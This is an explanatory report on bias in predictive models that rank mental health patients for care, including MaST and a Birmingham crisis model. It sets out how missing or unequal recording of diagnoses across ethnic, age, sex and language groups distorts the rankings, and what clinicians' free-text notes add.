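# Bias in Models That Rank Patients by Mental Health Need

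## What does it mean to rank patients by mental health need, and when is the ranking unfair?

Mental health services usually have more patients than their staff can see promptly, so someone has to decide who comes first. Clinicians have long done this using referral letters, case notes and what colleagues remember. Many services now also use predictive models, which use a patient's health record to score their chance of a bad outcome, such as a suicide attempt or an emergency admission. Seeing the patients with the highest scores first is called risk stratification. The US Department of Veterans Affairs does this for suicide risk, and a number of English health trusts do it for mental health crises. Researchers have built similar models for depression, anxiety and aggression.

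Services would like to rank patients by mental health need, meaning the care a patient requires, whether or not anyone has recorded or treated that need. But databases only record patients' past contact with services, and some groups have less recorded contact than others with the same amount of illness. Most of the fairness problems with these models come from these gaps in the records.

### From a record to a place in the queue

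Greater Manchester's mental health trust, a public body that runs National Health Service care in the area, has around 10,000 people on the caseloads of its community mental health teams. These teams of nurses, social workers and doctors look after people with serious mental illness outside hospital. The University of Manchester, which has studied the teams, reports 2,767 crisis events among their patients in the year to May 2021. Staff cannot reread 10,000 records every week to predict who will have the next crisis.

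A patient's record contains structured data in fixed fields, such as diagnosis codes, prescriptions, visit counts and questionnaire scores, and free text that clinicians write in their own words, such as progress notes and letters. Developers turn some of this into features, which are single measurable facts about the patient, and choose a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. During training, an algorithm uses past records and the outcomes that followed to adjust the weight on each feature until high scores tend to go to the patients who later had the outcome.

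Garriga, Mas and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records*, describe a system they built with a trust in Birmingham. They extracted 198 features from the records of 17,122 patients, including age, diagnosis, missed appointments and the number of weeks since the last crisis. The label was whether a crisis episode began within the next 28 days. A crisis event entered the data whenever a patient urgently needed crisis services, such as an emergency assessment or a hospital admission. This is a proxy label, since it records the use of services as a stand-in for need. Someone who has a crisis at home and contacts nobody is labelled as having had no crisis.

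The last part is the threshold, the score above which the model flags a patient. It often depends on how much time staff have. In Birmingham, each of four teams received a dashboard every two weeks with its 25 highest-scoring patients, so the patient ranked 26th was not flagged, however high their score. Because the list has a fixed length, when a model scores one group of patients too low, other patients take their places.

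*Developing clinical informatics to support direct care and population health management* (2025) describes VIEWER, a South London tool for allocating resources both within a single caseload and across a general population.

### MaST in English community teams

The Management and Supervision Tool (MaST) is a commercial system from the data company Holmusk. Community teams in Merseyside, Greater Manchester, Essex and north-east London use it, and its use is still spreading. National Health Executive's *NHS trust pilots tool to strengthen community mental health care* reports that a Black Country trust has begun a pilot. Bradford District Care NHS Foundation Trust's *Roll-out of decision support tool for community mental health services* (2026) announces that Bradford is introducing the tool too.

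Patel, Oram and colleagues (2022) describe the algorithm in *Derivation and Validation of the Management and Supervision Tool (MaST)*. They derived it from structured data on 2,620 patients in one trust and tested it on 107,879 patients in five others. It predicts admission to a psychiatric hospital, or acceptance by a community crisis service, within 28 days. The inputs include age, gender, accommodation, employment, previous contacts with mental health services, and legal status under the Mental Health Act (whether the patient is under detention or a compulsory community treatment order). The weights come partly from earlier research and partly from NHS records. The factors associated with the greatest risk included a recent crisis, several past crises, a high number of contacts in recent weeks, detention, accommodation and employment status. The algorithm therefore relies a good deal on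 past use of services to predict future use.

MaST sorts patients into fifths by score. Patel and colleagues found between 64% and 80% of crises in the top fifth. A second abstract, *The Management and Supervision Tool (MaST)* (Patel, Oram and colleagues, 2022), calls this range "accuracy". That is a loose use of the word, because the range measures the share of crises that the top fifth catches, and a tool can catch most crises while also flagging many people who never have one. Holmusk fully funded the work in that abstract.

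The Health Research Authority's *The value of AI in mental health services* reports a newer evaluation by the University of Manchester, with Holmusk as a partner. It used data on 35,943 people referred to a community team between March 2023 and March 2026. The fifth of people with the highest scores had 75% of the crises, and the top two fifths had 88%. These are good figures, but one crisis in four happened to someone outside the top fifth.

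Teams were already using MaST in those years, so a well-timed visit could have prevented a crisis and made a correct prediction look like a false alarm. The distortion is probably modest, because the researchers concluded from 85 interviews and 90 observations of meetings that staff relied more on their own experience and their knowledge of the patient than on the algorithm's predictions.

It is harder to establish whether MaST improves care. The Health Economics Unit's *Management and Supervision Tool (MaST) in the community mental health service* reports falling crisis rates at the Mersey Care trust and an estimated saving of £1.7 million in six months. But the trust introduced the tool shortly before COVID-19 and was redesigning its services at the same time. At NELFT, the north-east London trust, the share of people waiting more than 28 days for an assessment fell from 68% to 49% between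 June and December 2024, but the trust published no comparison with teams that lacked the tool.

None of these publications reports MaST's accuracy by ethnicity, sex or age. A trust therefore cannot tell from them whether the 75% holds for its Black patients, for women, or for people new to the service. The Manchester data probably cover enough patients to answer at least some of these questions.

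The closest substitute is the Birmingham model, which has a similar outcome and the same 28-day window. Garriga and colleagues checked its performance by group and found that its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients, was 7% lower for Black patients than for White patients. They chose not to investigate why, citing the number of known and unknown biases they could not control for.

### Counting hits and misses

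To see how the accuracy measures differ, suppose group A has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are in need. The model flags 200 patients, and 160 of them are in need, so it misses 40 people who needed care and flags 40 who did not.

| Measure | Definition | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or true positive rate | Share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags | 160 of 200, or 80% |
| False negative rate | Share of patients with the outcome whom the model misses; one minus sensitivity | 40 of 200, or 20% |
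| False positive rate | Share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags | 40 of 800, or 5% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who have the outcome | 160 of 200, or 80% |
| AUC | Chance that a random patient with the outcome scores above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing | Requires individual scores |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate of the outcome | Requires individual scores |

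Sensitivity and positive predictive value are equal here only because the model flags exactly as many patients as are in need. If staff had time for 100 patients instead of 200, even a perfect model could not get sensitivity above 50%. Low sensitivity can therefore result from a small team as well as from a bad model.

Real crises are also much rarer than need in group A, which lowers the positive predictive value. In Birmingham, a crisis followed within 28 days in about 4% of cases, and at one threshold the model had a sensitivity of 58% and a false positive rate of 15%. Out of 1,000 scores, about 40 would precede a crisis, and the model would flag 23 of them. It would also flag 144 of the other 960, so 14% of its 167 flags would be correct. Similarly, MaST's AUC in Manchester was 0.85, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged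 over all levels of sensitivity, was 0.23.

AUC calculated separately for each group can miss unfairness between groups, because it measures only how well the model orders patients within each group. If a model took ten points off the score of every patient in one group, their order and the group's AUC would stay the same, but fewer of them would reach the threshold. The 7% gap in Birmingham shows that the model orders Black patients less accurately, but not whether it flags too few or too many of them.

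Checking calibration does detect a shift of that kind. If the model gives a set of patients a 10% risk, about one in ten of them should go on to have the outcome. But calibration alone is a weak test, because a model that gave every patient the average risk would pass it without ranking anyone.

### Missed, or wrongly flagged

A patient whom the model misses loses care or gets it later. How much care they lose depends on what staff do with low scores. NHS England's *A caseload management and supervision tool for community mental health services* lists among MaST's benefits that Mersey Care moved more people from its specialist teams to primary care, voluntary services or other community support. The Zero Suicide Alliance, a charitable network, similarly says in its own account of the trust's work that higher scorers need enhanced care and lower scorers might do better in another service.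 A patient whose score is wrongly low could therefore lose the specialist team, which is much worse than missing a phone call.

A wrong flag may do a patient very little harm. The Birmingham teams reviewed each flag and planned a phone call in 5% of cases and a visit in 8%; in most of the others they were already managing the risk. An error there mainly wastes staff time. Other flags can do more harm. On a psychiatric ward, a flag for aggression can lead to closer observation, restraint or sedation, and a flag for suicide risk can lead to an involuntary admission. A warning in the notes can also affect how later clinicians see the patient, even after everyone has forgotten that it came from an algorithm.

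Which error matters more depends on what the flag triggers. A service should care most about missing people if the flag leads to a friendly phone call, and about wrongly flagging them if it leads to restraint. Even when the flag leads only to a call, there can be too many false positives. In an interview for *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, one pediatrician preferred false positives to false negatives in a suicide-risk alert but warned that "if you get too many false positives, people will ignore it."

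According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, England's national guideline body, NICE, advised in 2022 that services should not use risk tools to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. MaST predicts the use of crisis services, so the advice does not clearly cover it. Still, moving patients with low scores out of specialist care is close to the practice NICE advised against. How far staff defer to the score therefore matters a great deal. GMMH, the Greater Manchester trust, tells patients that staff use the software to help make treatment decisions, while EPUT, the Essex trust, stresses in *New digital tool helps nurses provide mental health support* that it does not replace nurses' judgement.

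### Unequal need and unequal records

Researchers have defined several criteria for a fair model. Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in every group, so a model that finds 80% of the people in need in group A should find 80% in every other group. Equalised odds requires both sensitivity and the false positive rate to be the same in every group. Calibration by group requires patients with the same score to have the same observed rate of the outcome in every group. Researchers have proven that an imperfect model cannot in general meet all these criteria when the outcome is more common in one group than another, so a service has to choose among them. The harms described above are a reasonable guide. Equal opportunity suits a list whose main danger is leaving people out, and equalised odds is a better fit where a wrong flag can cause harm.

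None of these criteria requires groups to have the same average score. If people without stable housing really have more crises, a good model will put more of them near the top of the ranking. Giving every group an equal share of the flags would then take care away from people who need it.

The ranking is unfair when two patients with the same need get different places because services know more about one of them. Suppose two men are equally ill, but one has been through the local crisis team twice, while the other has relied on his family or sought help in a city whose records do not reach this trust. The Birmingham model treats the absence of an event as information, so a patient with no recorded hospital stay gets a lower score than he would with one. This is sensible for most patients, because people who have never been in hospital are generally less ill, but it underestimates the second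 man's need. If his circumstances are common in his ethnic or migrant group, the model will tend to rank members of that group too low.

Sparse records also make the ranking less accurate in general. When the Birmingham trust had recorded nothing about a patient for a year or more, the model's AUC fell to 0.617, not far above guessing. Garriga and colleagues also excluded everyone with fewer than two recorded crisis episodes, because they wanted to predict relapse and needed a history of crises. The model therefore did not rank people who had never reached crisis services.

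As a partial safeguard, MaST's dashboard also shows staff which patients have gone without recent contact. This helps people on a caseload whom the team has lost sight of, but not people who were never referred. The tool also depends on how carefully staff fill in its fields. According to NHS England, Mersey Care's teams changed how they recorded data once they saw that accurate entries made the results more useful. This is good practice, but it implies that a patient's score depends partly on how diligently their team keeps records.

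Distinguishing unequal need from unequal recording requires evidence from outside the records, such as a survey that asks everyone the same questions. Fairness criteria are not enough on their own, because analysts calculate them against a label taken from the same records. *Measuring the reliability of trustworthy healthcare AI for mental health risk prediction*, a research project's description of its aims, notes that diagnosis depends on a person's willingness to seek care and talk openly about symptoms, both of which vary with culture and demography. Where services under-diagnose a group, enforcing a fairness criterion can increase the bias. If a trust records only half of one group's crises, a model that matches the records perfectly will estimate that group's risk at half its true level, and checking calibration by group will not reveal the error.

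## Whose mental health problems are missing from coded records?

A mental health problem becomes a code that a model can learn from only after several steps. The person has to reach a service, say what is wrong and be understood. A clinician then has to make a diagnosis and enter it in a structured field, and the code has to reach the organisation that runs the model. Some patients are lost at every step, more from some groups than from others.

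The most convincing studies of these losses check people's records for problems found by interview or questionnaire, or compare one organisation's records with another's. Many others only compare diagnosis rates between groups, so they cannot distinguish unequal recording from unequal need.

### Reaching a service

England's Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey measures symptoms in a sample of adults, whether or not they have sought help. *Mental health treatment and service use*, by Clery, Morris and colleagues, reports that in the 2023/4 survey 18.4% of White British adults were taking medication or having therapy for their mental health, compared with 8.2% of Black adults and 4.1% of Asian adults. These percentages include people who were well, because some ethnic groups had too few people with symptoms to analyse separately. *What does the Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey tell us*, from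 the Centre for Mental Health, reports similar rates of common mental health conditions across ethnic groups, so lower need probably does not explain a gap this wide. But the samples were small, and the size of the gap among people who are ill has to be inferred.

The evidence for a difference by age is stronger, because Clery and colleagues could restrict the comparison to people with symptoms. Among those aged 75 and over, 21.9% were having treatment, compared with 53.5% of those aged 25 to 34. Only 2.3% of the older group had asked for treatment and not received it, compared with 19.6% of people aged 16 to 34, which suggests that many older people never asked. Treatment rates were similar for men and women with symptoms, and for people with symptoms in richer and poorer neighbourhoods.

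In *Diagnosis provision by young people's mental health services*, Lewis, Meehan and colleagues (2026) estimated how many teenagers with mental disorders are missed before they first see a health professional, and how many are missed afterwards. They took rates of five disorders, including depression, generalised anxiety and ADHD, from interviews with a national sample of 18-year-old twins, adjusted them for sex and neighbourhood deprivation, and applied them to the 223,404 17-year-olds who lived in four South London boroughs between 2009 and 2024. They estimated that about 81,000 had one of the disorders in the previous year, and that about 21,600 of those had also seen a GP, counsellor or other professional about their mental health. The local mental health trust, South London and Maudsley, had recorded a diagnosis for 5,132.

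Roughly three quarters of the teenagers with a disorder had not sought help, and the trust had diagnosed 23.8% of those who had. Overall, it had diagnosed 6.3% of those with a disorder. Among those who had sought help, girls were less likely than boys to have a diagnosis, and young people from minority ethnic groups were less likely to have one than White young people. The trust had diagnosed 3.9% of the help-seekers who had generalised anxiety, compared with 34.4% of those who had ADHD.

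The number of ill teenagers is an estimate from interviews in 2012 and 2013, and the trust's records leave out diagnoses by GPs and private doctors. These problems are unlikely to explain such a large shortfall. The ethnic difference is less certain, because Lewis and colleagues had to combine Black, Asian, Mixed and Other teenagers into one group due to small numbers.

### Saying what is wrong

People who do reach a clinician may not mention their mental health, or may describe it in a way that the clinician does not recognise. Ronaldson, Ramasawmy and colleagues (2026), in *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups*, looked for any history of depression among 502,140 middle-aged and older volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They used questionnaires, hospital data and GP records. After adjustment for age, sex, deprivation and physical illness, the odds that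 they would find depression were 0.40 times as high for Black participants as for White ones. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a ratio below 1 means that it is less likely.)

Ronaldson and colleagues suggest three reasons. Black and Asian participants may really have had less depression, the questionnaires and records may be bad at detecting it in them, or they may not have disclosed it because of stigma. The team leans towards poor detection. Among people with a known history of depression, Black and South Asian participants were less likely to report long periods of sadness or loss of interest, the core symptoms in the diagnostic manuals. They were also more likely to have mainly physical symptoms. A doctor who looks mainly for sadness could easily miss depression in someone who describes exhaustion and poor sleep.

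This is plausible, but the analysis of symptoms included only 300 Black and 282 South Asian participants, all of whom the study had already identified as having had depression. It cannot show what people the study missed would have said. The team also did not measure stigma or distrust of doctors, which papers in this literature often give as explanations for missing diagnoses, usually without direct evidence.

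### From a questionnaire to a diagnosis

Some services give everyone a questionnaire to try to avoid relying on what patients volunteer. American maternity care does this for depression, but language is still a barrier. *Language-Related Differences in Prenatal Depression Screening Uptake in the USA Midwest, 2019–2024* (Luff, Noah and colleagues, 2026) examined 92,063 pregnancies in one health system. In 2019, the probability of screening during pregnancy was about the same for women who preferred English (0.50) and Spanish (0.51), and slightly lower for those who preferred another language (0.46). By 2024 it rose for all three groups, but less for women who preferred Spanish (0.72) or another language (0.65) than for those who preferred English (0.82). The system often sent the questionnaire through an online patient portal, which was only in English until it added Spanish in 2023.

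In Indiana, by contrast, women who did not speak English were more likely to have a screen. Ryckman, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Perinatal depression screening and diagnosis*, analysed 79,992 deliveries there and counted any screen from a year before birth to a year after it. Timing may explain part of the conflict. Only 17% of the Indiana women had a screen during pregnancy, whereas 88% had one around delivery, when staff can hand a questionnaire to nearly everyone. More screening did not lead to more diagnoses, however:

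| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio for a screen | Odds ratio for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 1.23 | 0.60 |
| Hispanic | White | 1.39 | 0.51 |
| Asian | White | 1.31 | 0.16 |
| Primary language not English | English | 1.31 | 0.36 |
| No insurance | Private insurance | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Public insurance | Private insurance | 0.94 (no clear difference) | 1.41 |
| Small rural town | Urban area | 0.66 | 1.07 (no clear difference) |

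The figures for uninsured women are consistent with cost keeping people away from care, although Ryckman and colleagues did not ask about cost. A more serious weakness is that they did not account for the women's questionnaire scores. Asian women may have had fewer diagnoses partly because fewer of them had high scores. Ryckman and colleagues cite earlier research in Minnesota that did use the scores. Among women who scored high during pregnancy, the odds of a diagnosis were 0.40 times as high for Black women as for White women, but there was no such gap after birth.

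The best British evidence of this kind comes from Bradford, a poor and ethnically mixed city in northern England. In *Evaluation of ethnic disparities in detection of depression and anxiety*, Prady, Pickett and colleagues (2016) linked the GP records of 8,991 mothers to data from a study that had recruited them during pregnancy between 2007 and 2010. Most had filled in a 28-item questionnaire about distress. The researchers counted a woman as potentially missed if she scored 15 or more and her GP record had no sign of depression or anxiety from six months before conception until the birth. That cutoff is strict, since the usual threshold is between five and eight.

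Pakistani women who answered in English were twice as likely as White British women to score 15 or more (12.1% against 5.9%). Yet GPs had recorded depression or anxiety about twice as often for White British women as for women from minority groups. Prady and colleagues estimated that GPs had missed about 17% of White British women with a disorder and 45% of Pakistani women with one. Women from the minority groups were 2.3 to 2.7 times as likely to be missed as White British women. The gap was smaller with other cut-offs but did not disappear. The ratios were 1.8 to 2.1 with a threshold of nine, and 1.4 to 1.9 when the team took the highest-scoring tenth of each group.

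The Pakistani women had slightly more contact with their GPs than the White British women did, so failure to reach a doctor cannot be the main reason for the missing codes. Their problems were missed during consultations or not coded afterwards. Language probably contributed, as fewer than 1% of the women who did not use English had a code showing that they had been screened.

A GP who is unsure of a diagnosis, or who wants to spare a patient a label, can enter a code for a symptom such as low mood instead. A model that learns only from diagnosis codes would then treat that patient as having no mental health problem. In the Bradford study, Prady and colleagues counted symptom codes, prescriptions and referrals along with diagnoses, so this habit cannot explain the gap they found. A model restricted to diagnosis codes would probably miss even more women than they estimated. Their combined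 count does not show whether GPs use symptom codes more for some groups than for others.

Most studies of GP records are larger than this but have no questionnaire to check against. *Access to psychological therapies amongst patients with a mental health diagnosis* (Catalao, Broadbent and colleagues, 2024) analysed 410,922 working-age patients in the London borough of Lambeth, of whom 26.9% had a recorded mental health diagnosis. Compared with White British patients, the adjusted odds ratios for a recorded diagnosis were 1.00 for Black Caribbean patients, but 0.49 for Black African patients, 0.44 for Asian patients and 0.48 for White patients who were not British. Lambeth has large Portuguese and South American communities, so migration and language may matter as much as race.

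The pattern also varies by diagnosis. In Lambeth, the odds of having a recorded severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia, were more than twice as high for Black Caribbean patients as for White British patients. A model's training data could therefore include too few depression codes for Black African patients but plenty of codes for psychosis. Catalao and colleagues had no independent measure of illness, so their figures show differences in recording, from which under-recording can only be inferred.

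National surveys of both symptoms and diagnoses add evidence of under-recording, although they rely on people remembering what their doctors told them. In Brazil, according to *Racial Inequality in the Prevalence of Symptom-Based Depression Versus Self-Reported Medical Diagnosis*, Black and White adults had almost identical odds of depression on a symptom questionnaire, but Black adults' odds of reporting a diagnosis were 0.77 times those of White adults. In the United States, *Mental health outcomes among United States remote-eligible working adults post COVID-19* found that Asian adults had higher odds of frequent anxiety but lower odds of an anxiety diagnosis.

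### Suicidal thoughts without a code

Suicidal thoughts and self-harm are often missing from coded records because clinicians describe them in free text and leave the structured fields empty. Bittar, Velupillai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reviewing a Decade of Research Into Suicide and Related Behaviour* that England's national hospital data miss many emergency visits for self-harm when the patient is not admitted. Structured forms in psychiatric services are often incomplete too. Among South London patients with schizophrenia and related disorders who died by suicide, staff had fully completed the risk assessment for only 43.6%. Patients with other diagnoses who died by suicide were much less likely to have a full assessment.

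American researchers have tried to find uncoded patients through their other conditions. *Identifying Undiagnosed High-Risk Suicidality Cases by Matching Patients* describes a search for people who had no code for suicidality but whose other diagnoses resembled those of people who did. Suicidality was common among the patients found this way. An earlier study of children's emergency visits, *Identifying undiagnosed high-risk suicidality cases through comorbidity-adjusted risk modeling*, gives inconsistent coding and stigma as likely reasons for the missing codes.

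Some evidence suggests that staff record suicidality less often for men than for women. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* reviewed the medical records of people in Sweden who had received specialist care for a physical illness and later died by suicide. Only about a quarter of these records mentioned suicidality at any point in the last two years of life, and 6% noted a raised risk. Staff were more likely to document suicidality if the patient was a woman or had been in contact with psychiatric care. Because everyone in the study died by suicide, a lower risk among the men is unlikely to explain the difference. The men may have said less about it, or staff may have asked them less often.

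*Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events* cites research showing that American hospitals coded self-injury more completely and accurately after they adopted a new edition of the diagnostic codes in October 2015. But all of this evidence comes from hospitals and specialist services, so we can infer little from it about how often GPs leave suicidal thoughts uncoded.

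### Passing the code on

English psychiatric trusts and general hospitals usually keep separate records, and diagnoses don't automatically move between them, so even a correct diagnosis in one may never reach the other. Mansour, Mueller and colleagues (2020) measured this under-recording in *Severe mental illness diagnosis in English general hospitals 2006-2017*. They identified 13,786 adults whom the South London and Maudsley trust had diagnosed with schizophrenia, a related disorder or bipolar disorder, and who were later admitted to a general hospital for any reason. They then searched for psychiatric codes in the national hospital data, which has room for up to 20 diagnoses per admission.

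Even though any psychiatric code counted, including one for a different disorder, only 76.7% of the patients ever had one. The other 3,212 had a severe mental illness but no psychiatric code in their general hospital records. Hospitals had entered a code from the right category for 56.4% of patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 49.7% of those with bipolar disorder.

Hospitals were much more likely to record a psychiatric code for patients who were admitted often. Among people with a single admission, 57.3% had a code, compared with 96.7% of those with eleven or more. Hospitals also entered a psychiatric code in 79.7% of emergency admissions for poisoning, where staff have an obvious reason to ask about mental health, but in only 33.1% of those related to pregnancy and childbirth. Mansour and colleagues note that different coding practices in maternity care may account for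 some of this difference.

Hospitals had recorded no psychiatric diagnosis for 27.6% of Black African and Caribbean patients, compared with 20.1% of White patients. After adjustment for age, sex, marital status, deprivation, symptoms, physical health, daily functioning and number of admissions, the odds of having no recorded diagnosis were 1.38 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 1.55). The adjusted odds ratio for Asian patients compared with White patients was 1.10, but the study included only 677 Asian patients, and the confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.38 means their odds could be higher or lower than those of White patients.

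Married patients were also more likely to have nothing recorded, which surprised the researchers. The adjusted odds for single patients were 0.72 times those for married patients. The difference remained after adjusting for symptoms, so milder illness among married patients probably doesn't fully explain it. Mansour and colleagues suggest that staff may ask fewer questions when a partner is there to help, or that a partner's support makes symptoms less apparent. Records can therefore be incomplete even for groups not usually considered disadvantaged.

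In 2006, hospitals entered a psychiatric code at 47.8% of patients' first emergency admissions after their diagnosis, compared with 75.4% in 2017. Most of the rise came between 2009 and 2012. Mansour and colleagues attribute the improvement to financial incentives, better coding and more psychiatric staff in general hospitals. A model trained on data from all these years could treat better recording as an increase in illness.

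The study treats the psychiatric trust's diagnosis as the truth, but the trust will sometimes have been wrong. If it gave a severe diagnosis to someone who had no mental illness, the general hospital was right to record nothing. Counting any psychiatric code reduces the error from disagreements over which disorder a patient has, but not from diagnosing illness where there was none. The study also leaves out everyone who never reached the trust, so hospitals probably miss more than the 23% it found. Most of the admissions were in South London. Some hospital doctors will have known about a patient's illness even though nobody coded it at discharge. That matters when judging the doctors, but a model that uses only codes would still lack the information.

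The ethnic difference at this step is nevertheless among the better measured ones, because a specialist had diagnosed every patient before the hospital could miss the diagnosis. Mansour and colleagues suggest language barriers, distrust, stigma and clinicians' bias as possible reasons for the difference, but they did not measure any of them.

Diagnoses also differ between GP and psychiatric records. In Lambeth, Catalao and colleagues looked at patients whose GP had coded depression and who had also been in contact with specialist services. Only 20.4% had a matching diagnosis in their specialist records. Even for severe mental illness, the figure was under 60%. Specialists may have good reasons to change a GP's diagnosis, so a mismatch is not always an error. But a model trained on GP records would learn from rather different patients than one trained on psychiatric records.

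Records also end up scattered when people have no regular place of care. *Healthy Immigrant Effect or Under-Detection*, a Canadian study of middle-aged and older adults, reports that 20.7% of racialised immigrants used walk-in clinics, compared with 15.5% of White people born in Canada. Racialised immigrants were also more likely to lack a usual place of care for minor problems. These patterns probably make their records less complete, though the figures do not show this directly.

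### When the record does not say who the patient is

All these comparisons depend on recorded ethnicity, which is often missing. In Lambeth, GPs had no ethnicity recorded for 14.8% of patients. In Catalao and colleagues' data, 29% of patients with a recorded ethnicity had a mental health diagnosis, compared with 15% of those with no recorded ethnicity. This is informative missingness, meaning that whether the data are missing is related to the patient's condition or access to care. People who rarely see a doctor give the practice few chances to ask about their ethnicity or notice that they are depressed.

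The expectation that people with more appointments have more complete records also underlies *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording*, a study of 25 million patients' GP records in England. It compares how complete ethnicity codes are in the whole population and in people with conditions such as diabetes and dementia, who need more appointments. An analysis that excludes everyone with no recorded ethnicity, as Catalao and colleagues' adjusted analysis did, loses many of the people with the thinnest records and may therefore misjudge how much illness goes unrecorded in each ethnic group.

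Information about gender identity is even scarcer. In the South London study of 17-year-olds, the trust had recorded a gender other than male or female for 0.6% of those with a diagnosis. Lewis and colleagues had to treat these patients' gender as missing because the population figures had no matching category. The study of 25 million GP records included only patients recorded as male or female in its comparison by sex. None of the British or American record studies described here compares patients by sexual orientation, so they cannot show whether services under-record depression or suicidal thoughts in gay, lesbian and bisexual patients. A health service that does not record sexual orientation cannot find this out from its own records either.

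## Do clinicians' notes supply what the codes leave out?

Clinicians often describe problems in free text that they never code, so giving the model their notes as well could fill some of the gaps. This will help all groups equally only if clinicians write about everyone with the same care and the model reads all of their notes equally well, and there is evidence against both conditions.

### What notes add

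The most encouraging results come from children's emergency care. In *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm*, Edgcomb, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined 3,828 emergency visits to a Southern California health system between 2017 and 2019, each by a different patient aged 6 to 17 with a mental health problem. Two trained annotators read each visit's record, including the notes, and decided whether the visit involved suicidal thoughts, self-harm or a suicide attempt. They agreed on 96.5% of visits, and child psychiatrists settled the rest. Overall, 46% of the visits counted as self-harm visits in this broad sense.

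The team then trained ten classifiers to reproduce these decisions, each using different information from the record. The simplest used only the chief complaint (the brief reason for the visit) and diagnosis codes for self-harm. Others used more of the structured data, the notes, or both. One method scored the notes with LLaMA, a large language model from Meta (a program trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language). LLaMA gave each note a score from −3 (definitely no self-harm) to +3 (definite self-harm), and each visit received the highest score among its notes.

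With only codes and chief complaints, the AUC was 0.865 overall, but it was 0.902 for girls and 0.817 for boys. Boys under 13 had the lowest figure of any combination of age and sex, at 0.753. The classifier that combined LLaMA's scores with all the structured data reached 0.977 overall and improved most for the groups that codes had served worst:

| Group | AUC with codes and chief complaint | AUC with all structured data and notes |
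|---|---|---|
| Hispanic boys aged 6 to 12 | 0.684 | 0.965 |
| Black boys aged 6 to 12 | 0.754 | 0.959 |
| Intellectual disability | 0.568 | 0.933 |
| Autism | 0.736 | 0.936 |
| Disruptive and conduct disorders | 0.703 | 0.858 |
| Psychotic disorders | 0.718 | 0.867 |
| Depressive disorders | 0.896 | 0.963 |

Across 20 demographic groups, the gap between the highest and lowest AUC fell from 0.285 to 0.100. Some of these groups were small, and chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of 20 such estimates. The confidence interval for Hispanic boys on codes alone, for example, ran from 0.579 to 0.789. The difference between boys and girls is much more certain because their confidence intervals do not overlap. A hospital that counted self-harm by its codes would probably overestimate the share of cases among girls.

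The notes account for only part of this. Using all the structured data without notes gave an AUC of 0.965, about the same as LLaMA's reading of the notes alone (0.962). Adding only the answers to a standard set of suicide screening questions that nurses ask in the emergency department raised the AUC from 0.865 to 0.935. Edgcomb and colleagues were surprised by how well the structured data did, and point out that such a system would be cheaper for hospitals to run and easier to anonymise.

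The classifier also used information that nobody has until the end of the visit. One of its more useful fields was whether the hospital had admitted the child to a psychiatric ward. So an AUC of 0.977 for recognising a past visit is weak evidence of how well a model could predict the next one. Better recognition would still help a ranking model, since past self-harm is among the strongest predictors of later suicidal behaviour. Edgcomb and colleagues did not test calibration.

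A more basic limitation is that the annotators themselves relied on the record. If nobody asked a nine-year-old boy about self-harm, or nobody recorded his answer, the annotators would have marked his visit as unrelated to self-harm, and the classifier would have been counted as correct for agreeing with them. The study is good evidence that records contain a lot that diagnosis codes omit, but it cannot measure what clinicians leave out of the record altogether.

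### Combining codes and notes

Predicting a future event is harder, and notes have helped less with it. In *Predictive structured–unstructured interactions in EHR models*, Bayramli, Castro and colleagues (2022) used codes and notes to predict patients' first recorded suicide attempt. They first compared how often conditions appeared in each source. Of the 4,324 patients with unspecified bipolar disorder in either source, 94% had it mentioned in their notes, but only about 30% had a code for it. For opioid dependence or abuse, 90% had a mention and 27% had a code. These figures somewhat exaggerate the under-recording, because a clinician may mention a disorder to rule it out or because a relative has it.

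With so much missing from the codes, one might expect notes to improve the predictions a great deal. In fact, the result depended on the algorithm:

| Data | AUC, naive Bayes | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 0.714 | 0.868 |
| Structured data only | 0.742 | 0.887 |
| Both | 0.743 | 0.902 |

Naive Bayes is a simple method that treats every item in the record as a separate piece of evidence. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can also learn that two items mean more together than apart. Bayramli and colleagues think this is why only the random forest benefited from the notes. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the patients who made no suicide attempt, adding the notes raised the random forest's sensitivity modestly, from 51% to 55%.

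The researchers also looked for pairs of items, one from the codes and one from the notes, whose relationship differed most between patients who attempted suicide and those who did not. The strongest pairs combined different kinds of facts. For example, a code for drug abuse was especially informative when combined with a note that mentioned prison, living on the street or an earlier suicide attempt. A code for opioid abuse combined with a mention of heroin added little information, because the two record nearly the same fact. So notes seem to be most useful for circumstances that codes describe badly, and a developer who uses them only to fill in missing diagnoses will probably be disappointed.

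These AUCs are for all patients together, so they do not show which groups gained. The study also left out about 2.3 million people with too few visits, who could not have gained because they had hardly any notes. Of these people, 11,316 had a recorded suicide attempt, compared with about 23,700 of the people included. Nearly a third of the patients known to have attempted suicide therefore had records too thin for the analysis.

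### Do clinicians write the same things about everyone?

Notes can supply what the codes leave out only if a clinician wrote the problem down, and for some patients no one will have. If a GP in Bradford never asked a Pakistani mother about her mood, neither her notes nor her coded fields would record it.

In real records, it is hard to tell whether a clinician wrote less about a patient because there was less to write. Fairfax and Wilder (2026), in *Race and gender disparities in mental health documentation in primary care*, avoided this problem with an experiment. They showed 111 practising healthcare providers in the United States videos of patients who varied by race and gender, and compared what the providers wrote. The providers documented fewer mental health concerns for Black patients and requested or recommended mental health follow-up less often. They also judged the White patients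 to be in significantly worse mental health. They wrote more to justify questions or remarks about alcohol and drugs when the patient was male.

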